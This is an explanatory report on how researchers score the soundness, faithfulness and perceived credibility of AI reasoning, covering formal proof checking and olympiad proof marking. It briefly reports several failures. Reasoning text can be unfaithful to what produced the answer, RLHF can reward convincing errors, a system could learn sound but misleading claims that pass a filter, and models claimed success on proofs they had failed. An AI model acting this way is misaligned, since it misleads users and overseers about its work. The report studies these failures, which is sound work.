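# Measuring whether AI reasoning is sound and whether people believe it

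## What soundness, credibility and hallucination mean, and how each is scored

Many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out a series of steps before or alongside their answers. These steps are called a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or reasoning text. The steps can be correct, convincing, both or neither. Logicians and mathematicians have long had ways to decide whether reasoning is correct, while psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have quite different ways to find out whether people believe it. The two groups use some of the same words to mean different things, so their numbers can look comparable when they are not.

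### Validity and soundness

Logicians call an argument valid when no argument of the same form could have true premises and a false conclusion. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. Both definitions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* sets out, apply to deductive arguments, the kind that aim to guarantee their conclusions. Here is one that is valid but unsound:

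> Every prime number is odd. Two is a prime number. Therefore two is odd.

If both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. But the first premise is false (two is the exception), so the argument establishes nothing. The next one fails differently:

> Every prime number above two is odd. Seven is odd. Therefore seven is a prime number.

The premises and conclusion are all true, but the argument is still invalid. If we replace seven with nine, the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. Someone who reasons this way about seven reaches a true conclusion through an invalid step. This is why, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a flaw in an argument is not a reason to reject its conclusion.

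On the usual view, validity depends only on an argument's form, so a checker can in principle test it without knowing the subject. Soundness also requires true premises, so checking it takes knowledge of the subject. A marker with no medical training might follow the logic of a model's diagnosis but not know whether the drug interaction in its second line exists.

Both properties are harder to judge in ordinary prose. Writers leave premises out. For example, "it is Tuesday, so the museum is closed" is valid only with the unstated premise that the museum closes on Tuesdays, and a grader has to decide whether to add it. Much of what people want from AI systems, such as forecasts, is not deductive. The nearest equivalent of validity there is whether the premises, if true, would make the conclusion likely.

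### What a grader can score

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator. The answer is correct, so a grader who checks only the answer would give it full marks, but the step is invalid. Crossing out the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9, when the true value is 1/3.

That grader measures final-answer accuracy, the share of questions whose last line is right, regardless of the reasoning above it. This score is easy to compute, since a program can compare the last line with an answer key, and developers usually report it when they announce how well a model reasons. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, object that it gives little help in working out how a model arrived at an answer. A model can reach the same last line by recalling a memorised solution, taking a lucky shortcut or deriving the answer properly.

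A grader who scores each step will catch the cancelled 6s. Graders can mark the whole text right or wrong, find the first wrong step, or judge each step in light of those before it. Scores from these methods are not interchangeable. A ten-step argument with one bad step scores 90 per cent if the grader counts correct steps, even though the argument is unsound.

Graders also differ over what makes a step good. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria in use under four headings:

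- groundedness: the step agrees with the question and with any documents supplied;
- validity: the step follows from earlier ones, or at least contains no mistake;
- coherence: earlier steps have already introduced whatever the step uses;
- utility: the step brings the right answer nearer.

A scorer can estimate a step's utility from the answer key alone, by measuring how often attempts that continue from that step end in the right answer. An invalid step can therefore score well. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 would, for example, because it gives the correct answer, 1/4. Coherence is partly subjective, because annotators disagree about which obvious steps a writer may skip. In this literature, "valid" often covers correct arithmetic and true statements as well as correct inference, so it is closer to what logicians call "sound".

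The link between the steps and the conclusion is graded separately, because a solution's steps can all be true without supporting its conclusion. Suppose a model computes the first five values of n² + n + 41 (41, 43, 47, 53 and 61), correctly checks that each is prime, and concludes that the expression is prime for every whole number n. The conclusion doesn't follow from those five cases, and it is also false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

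Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning text reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Reading the text more closely can't settle this, because it depends on the model's computation. Nwadike and colleagues describe a simple test, which is to change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes too. Reasoning text can be faithful or sound without being both. If a model simplified 16/64 by cancelling the 6s, and wrote that it did, it gave a faithful account of bad reasoning. If it retrieved 1/4 from memory and then wrote out a textbook division by 16, the written reasoning is sound but played no part in producing the answer. Experiments have shown that reasoning text can be unfaithful, so graders cannot assume that it is faithful. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many papers instead use "faithful" to mean consistent with the question or a source document.

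How far any of these scores can be trusted depends on who or what does the checking. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks where they exist, such as recomputing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying a log of the tools the model used. Where none exists, a person or another model has to judge the text against a rubric, and they treat the result as weaker evidence. Often the judge is a model, which researchers call an automatic marker, judge or verifier.

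### How researchers measure belief

Perceived credibility is how far readers believe, trust or accept an output. Researchers can measure it by asking readers directly. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), for example, participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate) and rated their confidence in that judgement. Afterwards they rated the system's overall competence, reliability, likability and helpfulness, and their own willingness to use it in future.

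Longer questionnaires are designed to catch careless answering. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) pairs each favourable statement with an unfavourable one. Readers rate how far the model's reasoning was logically structured and supported by facts, and how far it contained unfounded or illogical steps, each from −2 to +2. Subtracting the second rating from the first and dividing by 4 gives a score between −1 and +1. Someone who mildly agrees with both statements scores 0, and a separate consistency figure records the contradiction. The scale's designers acknowledge that people cannot report an error they cannot detect, so a model that is confidently and undetectably wrong will score high.

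The alternative is to watch what readers do. Common behavioural measures include:

- acceptance: whether the reader takes the output as correct, or adopts its recommendation;
- agreement with the verdict: how often the reader's final decision matches the model's;
- switching: how often the reader abandons an initial decision after seeing the model's;
- error flagging: whether the reader marks the faulty passage, often a planted error that researchers have inserted at a known place;
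- checking: whether the reader opens a source, redoes a calculation or asks a follow-up question.

Agreement is the weakest of these as a sign of belief, because it also counts readers who would have given the same answer without the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain how a two-stage design deals with this. The reader decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. Researchers can then look only at cases where the reader's first answer differed from the AI's, and measure how often readers switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The design is somewhat unrealistic, since people do not normally commit to an answer before asking a chatbot.

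People's ratings of a system can differ from how they use it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) treats trust as an attitude, best measured by questionnaire, and reliance as a behaviour, best measured by observation. The attitude is usually about the system in general, while a decision to rely on it concerns one output and depends on time pressure, the effort of checking and whether there are alternatives. One student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at maths but still relied on it when stuck at two in the morning with nobody else to ask. A person may also trust a system and still check its figures because the stakes are high. Checking is especially hard to interpret in records of ordinary conversations. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, these records show what users typed next but mostly not their private beliefs or later decisions.

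### Sound or unsound, accepted or rejected

Whether trust or acceptance is good or bad depends on what the reader accepted, so the basic record of any reader experiment is a table with four cells.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is sound | Justified acceptance | Good output lost (under-reliance) |
| Output is unsound | False acceptance (over-reliance) | Justified rejection |

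The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of unsound outputs that readers accept. Discrimination is how well readers tell sound outputs from unsound ones, regardless of how readily they accept outputs in general. The false acceptance rate alone cannot measure discrimination, because a reader who rejects every output has a rate of zero even if they can't tell which outputs are sound.

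Many experiments instead sort their rows by whether the AI's answer was correct. Cancelling the 6s gives a correct answer through unsound reasoning, so it belongs in the top row of such a table but the bottom row of this one. A false acceptance rate for wrong answers therefore measures a different failure from a false acceptance rate for unsound reasoning.

An invented example shows why all four cells matter. One group of readers judges 100 sound and 100 unsound outputs from the answers alone, and a second group judges the same outputs with the reasoning text included.

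| | Answer alone | With reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs accepted, of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Unsound outputs accepted, of 100 | 40 | 65 |
| Gap | 20 points | 15 points |
| Right verdicts, of 200 | 120 | 115 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.61 |

With the reasoning text, readers accept 145 outputs, up from 100. They accept far more of the sound outputs, but the false acceptance rate also rises from 40 to 65 per cent, and readers separate sound from unsound outputs slightly less well than before. Reporting only the first row would therefore make the reasoning text look like a success.

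The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception. Imagine that each output strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and that the reader accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Sound outputs are on average more convincing than unsound ones, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread within each group. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula, which for acceptance reads:

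d′ = z(acceptance rate for sound outputs) − z(acceptance rate for unsound outputs)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With the answer alone, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a d′ of 0.51. With reasoning text, d′ is 0.842 minus 0.385, or 0.46. A d′ of 0 means that readers cannot tell sound outputs from unsound ones. A d′ of 2 would result, for example, from accepting 93 per cent of sound outputs and 31 per cent of unsound ones. Both values in the example are therefore low. If these readers saw one sound and one unsound output side by side, they would pick the sound one about 64 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 63 per cent with reasoning text, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

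The threshold has its own measure, c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means readers lean towards acceptance. In the example, the reasoning text mostly changed c. If it had changed only the threshold, readers who accepted 80 sound outputs would have accepted about 63 unsound ones, and the gap would still have shrunk to 17 points. d′ is needed because the raw gap mixes changes in threshold with changes in discrimination. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of accuracy and agreement rates, which don't show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

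A lower threshold can improve accuracy when most outputs are sound. The experimenter in the example chose equal numbers of sound and unsound outputs. If 95 per cent of outputs were sound, the same readers would reach the right verdict 60 per cent of the time without the reasoning text and 78 per cent of the time with it, simply because saying yes would usually be right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its model of advice-taking, in which a leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. Whether the extra right verdicts are worth the extra false acceptances depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

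The measure d′ is independent of the threshold only if convincingness follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups. Graded ratings can test that assumption, but accept-or-reject data cannot. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With 100 outputs of each kind and independent judgements, the difference between d′ values of 0.51 and 0.46 has a standard error of about 0.26. A real study with these counts could conclude that acceptance rose, but not that discrimination fell.

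The definition of a hit also varies between papers. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts catching an error as a hit and changing a true statement as a false alarm. For the same accept-or-reject decisions, the two conventions give the same d′, but the sign of c flips.

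### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, adds two features that most definitions share: the output looks plausible, and no intention to deceive lies behind it, which separates it from a human lie. The word comes from psychiatry and has its critics, some of whom object that a language model does not misperceive anything. Studies differ on what exactly they count, and the main varieties are these:

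- Contradicting a source. A model summarises a report that gives sales of 4 million and writes 5 million.
- Contradicting the world. A model names Sydney as the capital of Australia.
- Inventing a step in an argument. A proof cites a theorem that does not exist, or asserts that one line follows from another when it does not.

A summary can contradict its source and still be true, as when a document misdates a battle and the model gives the correct date without noting the correction. Some authors restrict "hallucination" to conflicts with a source, so an invented inference does not count. "Unsupported" also covers true statements, such as a correct figure that the model had no basis for, just as an argument can reach a true conclusion by a bad step.

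Hallucination and unsoundness overlap but are not the same. An argument that uses a made-up fact as a premise, such as the claim that every prime is odd, can still be valid, but it is unsound. An invented inference makes the argument invalid, and therefore also unsound. A model can also hallucinate without making an argument, for example by giving a false birthplace in reply to a one-line question.

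An abstention is a response that gives no answer because the model lacks the knowledge to do so. It differs from a refusal, which is made for safety or policy reasons, and from a hedge, which gives an answer but expresses doubt about it. An abstention gives the reader nothing to accept or reject, so it falls outside the four-cell table. Coverage is the share of questions a model attempts. Because a model can make fewer false statements by attempting fewer questions, any hallucination rate should be reported with coverage and with whether errors are counted per question asked or per answer given.

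### Training on human ratings

Perceived credibility also matters when developers train a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. This directly raises an estimate of human approval. Soundness can rise with approval when raters recognize sound reasoning and prefer it, but if they can't tell it from unsound reasoning, a convincing error can get as much reward as a correct step.

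## Formal proof: reasoning checked by a computer program

If an argument is written in a sufficiently precise language, a program can check its validity without a human grader. Mathematicians call such a program a proof checker, and the one AI companies have used most for mathematics is Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, which has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the same theorem ran to 129 pages. Because Lean can check Claude's proof, nobody has to read all of it to know that the theorem follows.

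### How a proof checker works

A theorem in Lean has premises and a conclusion, written in a formal language in which every symbol has one fixed meaning. The proof is a chain of permitted steps from the premises to the conclusion. A small part of the Lean program, the kernel, checks the chain and accepts it only if every step is permitted.

Here is the argument about prime numbers from the previous section, the one that is valid but unsound, in Lean:

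```lean
theorem two_is_odd
    (Prime Odd : Nat → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ n, Prime n → Odd n)
    (h2 : Prime 2) :
    Odd 2 :=
  h1 2 h2
```

- The first line names the theorem. The name has no effect on the check.
- The second line introduces two properties that a whole number may or may not have. They are bare labels here, since nothing in the file defines "prime" or "odd".
- The third line is the first premise, labelled h1: for every n, if n is prime, then n is odd.
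- The fourth line is the second premise, h2: two is prime.
- The fifth line is the conclusion, that two is odd. The proof comes after the sign ":=".
- The last line is the proof. It applies h1 to the number 2, which gives "if two is prime, then two is odd", and then supplies h2, which gives "two is odd".

The kernel correctly accepts this, because the conclusion follows. Now suppose an author changes h2 to "seven is odd" and the conclusion to "seven is prime", and offers `h1 7 h2` as the proof. The kernel rejects it, even though the conclusion is true, because h1 applied to 7 requires a proof that seven is prime, and h2 is only a proof that seven is odd.

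People rarely write out every step of a real proof. They write short commands, which other parts of Lean expand into the full chain. Those parts can have faults, and so can the model that wrote the commands, but the kernel still has to check the result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses for language models because if a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. A fault in the kernel itself would be more serious, and one safeguard is to run the same proof through separately written checkers. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with more than 175,000 modules, passed two independent verifiers.

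In pure mathematics, validity and soundness nearly coincide. If the example used the standard definitions of prime and odd instead of two bare labels, its first premise would be false and nobody could prove it, so it would have to stay in the theorem as a visible assumption. Most published theorems rest only on definitions, stated conditions and a few standard axioms. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, including the placeholder that authors put in for a step they have not yet proved.

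### Translating ordinary reasoning into logic

Chatbots mostly write prose. To check it, developers can have a language model translate it into logical formulas, then pass those to a solver, a program that tests whether one formula follows from others. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) describes several systems built this way. Some test a claim against a database of verified facts, and others test a model's own reasoning.

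Suppose a model writes:

> The clinic is open on Monday unless Monday is a public holiday. Therefore the clinic is closed on Monday.

Let H stand for "Monday is a public holiday" and O for "the clinic is open on Monday". The translator might turn the first sentence into "if not H, then O". The second sentence is H, and the conclusion is "not O". The solver adds the opposite of the conclusion, O, to the premises and searches for a way to make all of them true. It finds one, in which Monday is a holiday and the clinic opens anyway, so it reports that the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

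But many people would read "unless" more strongly, to mean that the clinic opens if and only if Monday is not a holiday. With that formula, H and O cannot both be true, so the solver finds no counterexample and reports that the conclusion follows. The solver worked correctly both times, but the different translations of "unless" produced different verdicts.

Translation can go wrong in less obvious ways. If the translator writes "public holiday" as one symbol and "bank holiday" as another, the solver can't connect them, and a good argument fails. A good argument also fails if it depends on an unstated premise, like the museum's closing day in the previous section, until someone adds that premise. But a translator that adds premises freely can make a bad argument pass. Contradictory premises are worse, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the translator produces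 one by accident, the solver will approve any conclusion unless the system first tests whether the premises are consistent.

Translating prose leaves more room for these errors than writing a Lean proof does. When a model writes a Lean proof, a person only has to check that the theorem and its definitions match what they meant, because Lean's kernel checks the proof steps. But a person has to check every sentence of a translated page of prose against the original. A translator that got each sentence right 97 per cent of the time, independently, would get a whole ten-sentence argument right only about 74 per cent of the time.

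A system like this is therefore best tested as a grader with its own error rates. A useful report would give the share of sound arguments it certifies, the share of unsound arguments it certifies (its false acceptance rate) and the share of arguments it fails to translate at all. The solver's reliability is very weak evidence of any of these rates.

### Where the guarantee ends

A proof checker guarantees that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. People usually want to know whether the original argument, stated in ordinary language, is sound, and the formal version can differ from it slightly in ways that are hard to see.

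Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a bank's software never lets a balance fall below zero. She represents balances as natural numbers, which can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Her theorem then has a valid one-line proof, and the kernel accepts it. But the theorem is not the one she intended, because it holds even if the software lets a customer with £3 withdraw £5.

Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, thinks this kind of mismatch matters more than faults in the checker. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says Lean has a good track record, but an author may code a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies something other than what the author intended. He expects people to get better at coding theorems over time.

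A formal theorem can also be correct but weaker than the printed one. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. OpenAI's paper gives a running time for its new algorithm, but its Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker one, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It would therefore be wrong to call the paper's figure machine-checked. For Anthropic's paper, AI models rather than a mechanical check compared the Lean proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). A mechanical check could not have made the whole comparison, because the printed version is in ordinary mathematical English.

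A proof about software is limited mostly by the property that the engineers chose to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed programs huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash. A fuzz test can find a crash but can't show that none exists, whereas Claude's proofs cover every permitted input.

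The Russian-language site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or around 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

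The exact guarantee, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets it out, is that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. It applies to 239 test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Each of those conditions leaves something out:

- A larger file is outside the theorem.
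- So is an application that calls the library in a way that the test program does not.
- A copy compiled for a different kind of processor is a different program, and would need its own proof.
- If the model of the processor or operating system differs from the real one in some way that matters, the proof has a false premise. It is still valid, but it is no longer sound.

The property also doesn't guarantee that the library works correctly. An image decoder that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it, as long as it never crashed. To rule that out, someone has to specify the correct output and prove that the program produces it. OpenNET reports one such proof, in which Claude showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression algorithm meets the published specification.

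Even within the 64-megabyte limit, the result covers far more possible inputs than any test could try. But "formally verified" means that a particular theorem has been proved, and a reader who doesn't know which theorem can easily believe more about the software than anyone has proved.

### Sound claims that mislead

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Chan and colleagues argue that fact-checkers would have a problem even if every formal statement matched the intended one. A claim can follow from true premises and still lead readers to believe something the premises don't support.

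Their main example starts from one verified fact: tariffs for France will go up 10 per cent. The system has to check this claim:

> Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%.

In logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so the claim follows from the verified fact and the system approves it. But people who hear "A or B" usually assume that both are possible. Chan and colleagues draw this from research on mental models, a psychological theory of how people represent what they are told. Readers of the approved claim would tend to infer that tariffs might also rise for other countries, though the verified fact doesn't support this.

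"If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10 per cent" passes in the same way. Standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its second half is true. Readers tend to take "if" to mean "only if" as well, and conclude that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase.

Chan and colleagues object to adding a second test, for misleading implications, to the soundness test, because a system that required both would reject claims that people rightly accept. Suppose the database says it is possible that the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates by half a point. Most people would also accept that the Federal Reserve possibly won't. The second statement doesn't follow from the first in standard logic, so the system would reject it.

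That objection is correct, but it applies to the soundness test, not to adding a second test. The system would have rejected the Federal Reserve claim either way. A second test can still catch the tariff claim, though it may also reject some good claims by mistake. The reply therefore supports using logic as one check among others, but it doesn't show that soundness is enough on its own, which is the idea the paper disputes.

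The remedy that Chan and colleagues propose relies on logic too. A language model would list inferences that readers are likely to draw from a claim, a solver would test each one against the verified facts, and the claim's score would be the share that pass. For the tariff claim, a model might list four:

| Likely inference | Follows from the verified fact? |
|---|---|
| Tariffs will rise for at least one European country | Yes, given that France is in Europe |
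| Tariffs might rise for France | Yes |
| Tariffs might rise for other European countries | No |
| Nobody has yet settled which countries are affected | No |

The claim would score 0.5 instead of passing outright. The list here is invented, and the score depends on which inferences the model lists. A model that listed ten harmless inferences and one harmful one would give a misleading claim a high score.

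It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Chan and colleagues argue from constructed examples and earlier psychological studies, and do not count real fact-checks that went wrong this way. They do cite real "or" statements from a Federal Reserve press conference and BBC news reports, so the sentence form is fairly common. They also consider another reply, that a propagandist might well prefer a plain lie, and answer that an automated system could learn to produce sound but misleading claims if those were what got past the filter.

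### Proof without understanding

A checked proof can also give people good reason to believe a theorem long before anyone can explain why it is true. For example, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.

The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, each is a sum of products, with one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. A 10-by-10 table has about 3.6 million products, but the minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant quickly without calculating every product. Valiant conjectured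 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

More precisely, VP contains the families of polynomials that can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n³. The permanent is among the hardest members of the larger class VNP, so the two classes differ if no fixed power of n is enough to compute it. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's paper shows an n-by-n permanent needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, or equivalently n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), where c is a positive constant. The exponent on n grows slowly but without limit, so the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough to settle the conjecture.

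Claude wrote Anthropic's 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal (2026) noted in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no human mathematician had checked the proof when it came out. Experts accepted it anyway. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand, but he introduced his account of the techniques with "From what little I understand so far". Fortnow could already outline Anthropic's argument, which splits into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique. He could not say what the result means for the main research programme that had been working towards it.

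Other experts had been in this position since October, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen presumed that a proof extending his 2016 theorem was correct because a Lean version apparently existed. He expected to need time to digest the proof, and he found OpenAI's accompanying document opaque. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which she called the AI-written proof of the conjecture impossible to read without AI help.

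These are justified acceptances in this report's four-cell table, but the readers trusted the checker and the people or models who stated the theorem instead of judging the reasoning themselves. Such readers would do just as well with the text of the proof hidden.

Checking a proof's steps yourself doesn't guarantee that you understand it, either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on an early manuscript of Johan Håstad's well-known switching lemma, until he felt he had verified every step. When he presented it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had nothing to say. He says he only understood the lemma years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

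The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, now tests for understanding separately. *Explaining the New Policies*, which sets out STOC's rules for 2027, states that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worried about talks whose speakers could not answer basic questions about their own papers. It also expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the public list reached 1,665. Authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

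Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, and a good talk cannot make up for a gap in the written proof. The committee describes the rules as experiments. A well-rehearsed author might give a fluent talk about a proof he or she doesn't understand, and reviewers will have to judge from the video whether the author does.

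## Expert marking of full solutions, and automatic markers tested against it

A proof checker works only on reasoning written in its own formal language. Most reasoning text is ordinary prose, and the usual way to test it is to have an expert read and mark it. Mathematicians have long done this at olympiads, competitions in which school students write full proofs, and AI researchers now use almost the same method.

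### How experts mark a proof

Olympiad markers give each solution a whole number from 0 to 7. They work from a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number, and the points are:

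- 1 for reducing the problem to its simplest case;
- 2 for a counting argument which shows that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position;
- 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row;
- 2 for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots.

The scheme also caps a solution at 5 if its proof of the last claim is flawed, and at 3 if it stops after the counting argument. Working through particular examples earns no marks. Ma and colleagues told their markers to use the scheme as a reference rather than a rigid checklist, so a valid proof by another method could still get full marks.

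The scale is deliberately uneven. Under the guidelines in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a complete proof gets 7, a proof with minor errors gets 6, and a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results gets 1. A 3 therefore means that the proof fails but contains useful progress, not that it is three-sevenths sound. A model that averages 3.5 over ten problems might have written five perfect proofs or ten unfinished ones, so a report on soundness should also give the share of solutions that scored 6 or 7.

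### How far markers agree

Two experts can read the same proof and give it different marks. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts independently mark 48 solutions to USAMO problems, and measured their agreement in several ways:

| Measure | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Share of solutions with identical marks | 58% |
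| Within one point | Share with marks at most 1 apart | 85% |
| Mean absolute error | Average gap, ignoring its direction | 0.62 points |
| Pearson correlation | Whether the two sets of marks rise and fall together | 0.89 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, counting large gaps heavily | 0.76 |

The last measure, kappa, compares the average squared gap between the two experts' marks with the average squared gap if one expert's marks were shuffled at random among the solutions. Kappa is 1 minus the first divided by the second, so if the first is 1.2 and the second is 5, kappa is 1 − 1.2/5, or 0.76. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A constant difference between markers lowers kappa but not correlation, so a marker who always gave exactly two points less than a colleague would have a correlation of 1 with that colleague.

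Ma and colleagues got similar agreement on a larger set. Their experts double-marked 41 per cent of the solutions, were within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time, and settled the remaining differences by discussion. Right-or-wrong verdicts also contain errors. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human labels in the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 3,000 marked proofs, are 90.4 per cent accurate. One automatic marker already matched 87.67 per cent of the test labels, so when it disagrees with a label, the label may well be wrong.

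High agreement between markers doesn't prove that their marks are right. Both may have missed the same gap, and a shared marking scheme makes this more likely because it directs them to the same steps. In Ma and colleagues' study, a model wrote the marking schemes from published solutions, and the experts judged about 85 per cent of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

### Right answers without sound proofs

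By early 2025, the best models matched top human competitors on the AIME, a competition with numerical answers that serves as a qualifier for the USAMO. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They began testing within hours of the publication of the six USAMO problems, so the first models could not have seen the solutions in training. They later added newer models, bringing the total to 11. Each model tried each problem four times. Four markers with olympiad experience graded the solutions, two to each problem.

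The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 out of 42, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models each averaged 2 or less, and one of their 168 solutions got full marks.

The markers recorded the first serious fault in each solution. Flawed logic was the most common, and models also dismissed essential steps as "trivial" or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold. Their algebra and arithmetic were mostly good. Some faults looked like habits from training on questions with a single final answer. For example, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of a problem, then gave its final answer as 2. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models claimed success in all but two attempts, in which o3 said it could not produce a rigorous solution.

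*MathArena* (2025), a wider comparison of 30 models on recent competitions, found the same contrast. The best models often beat the top 1 per cent of human participants overall, but scored below 25 per cent on the USAMO.

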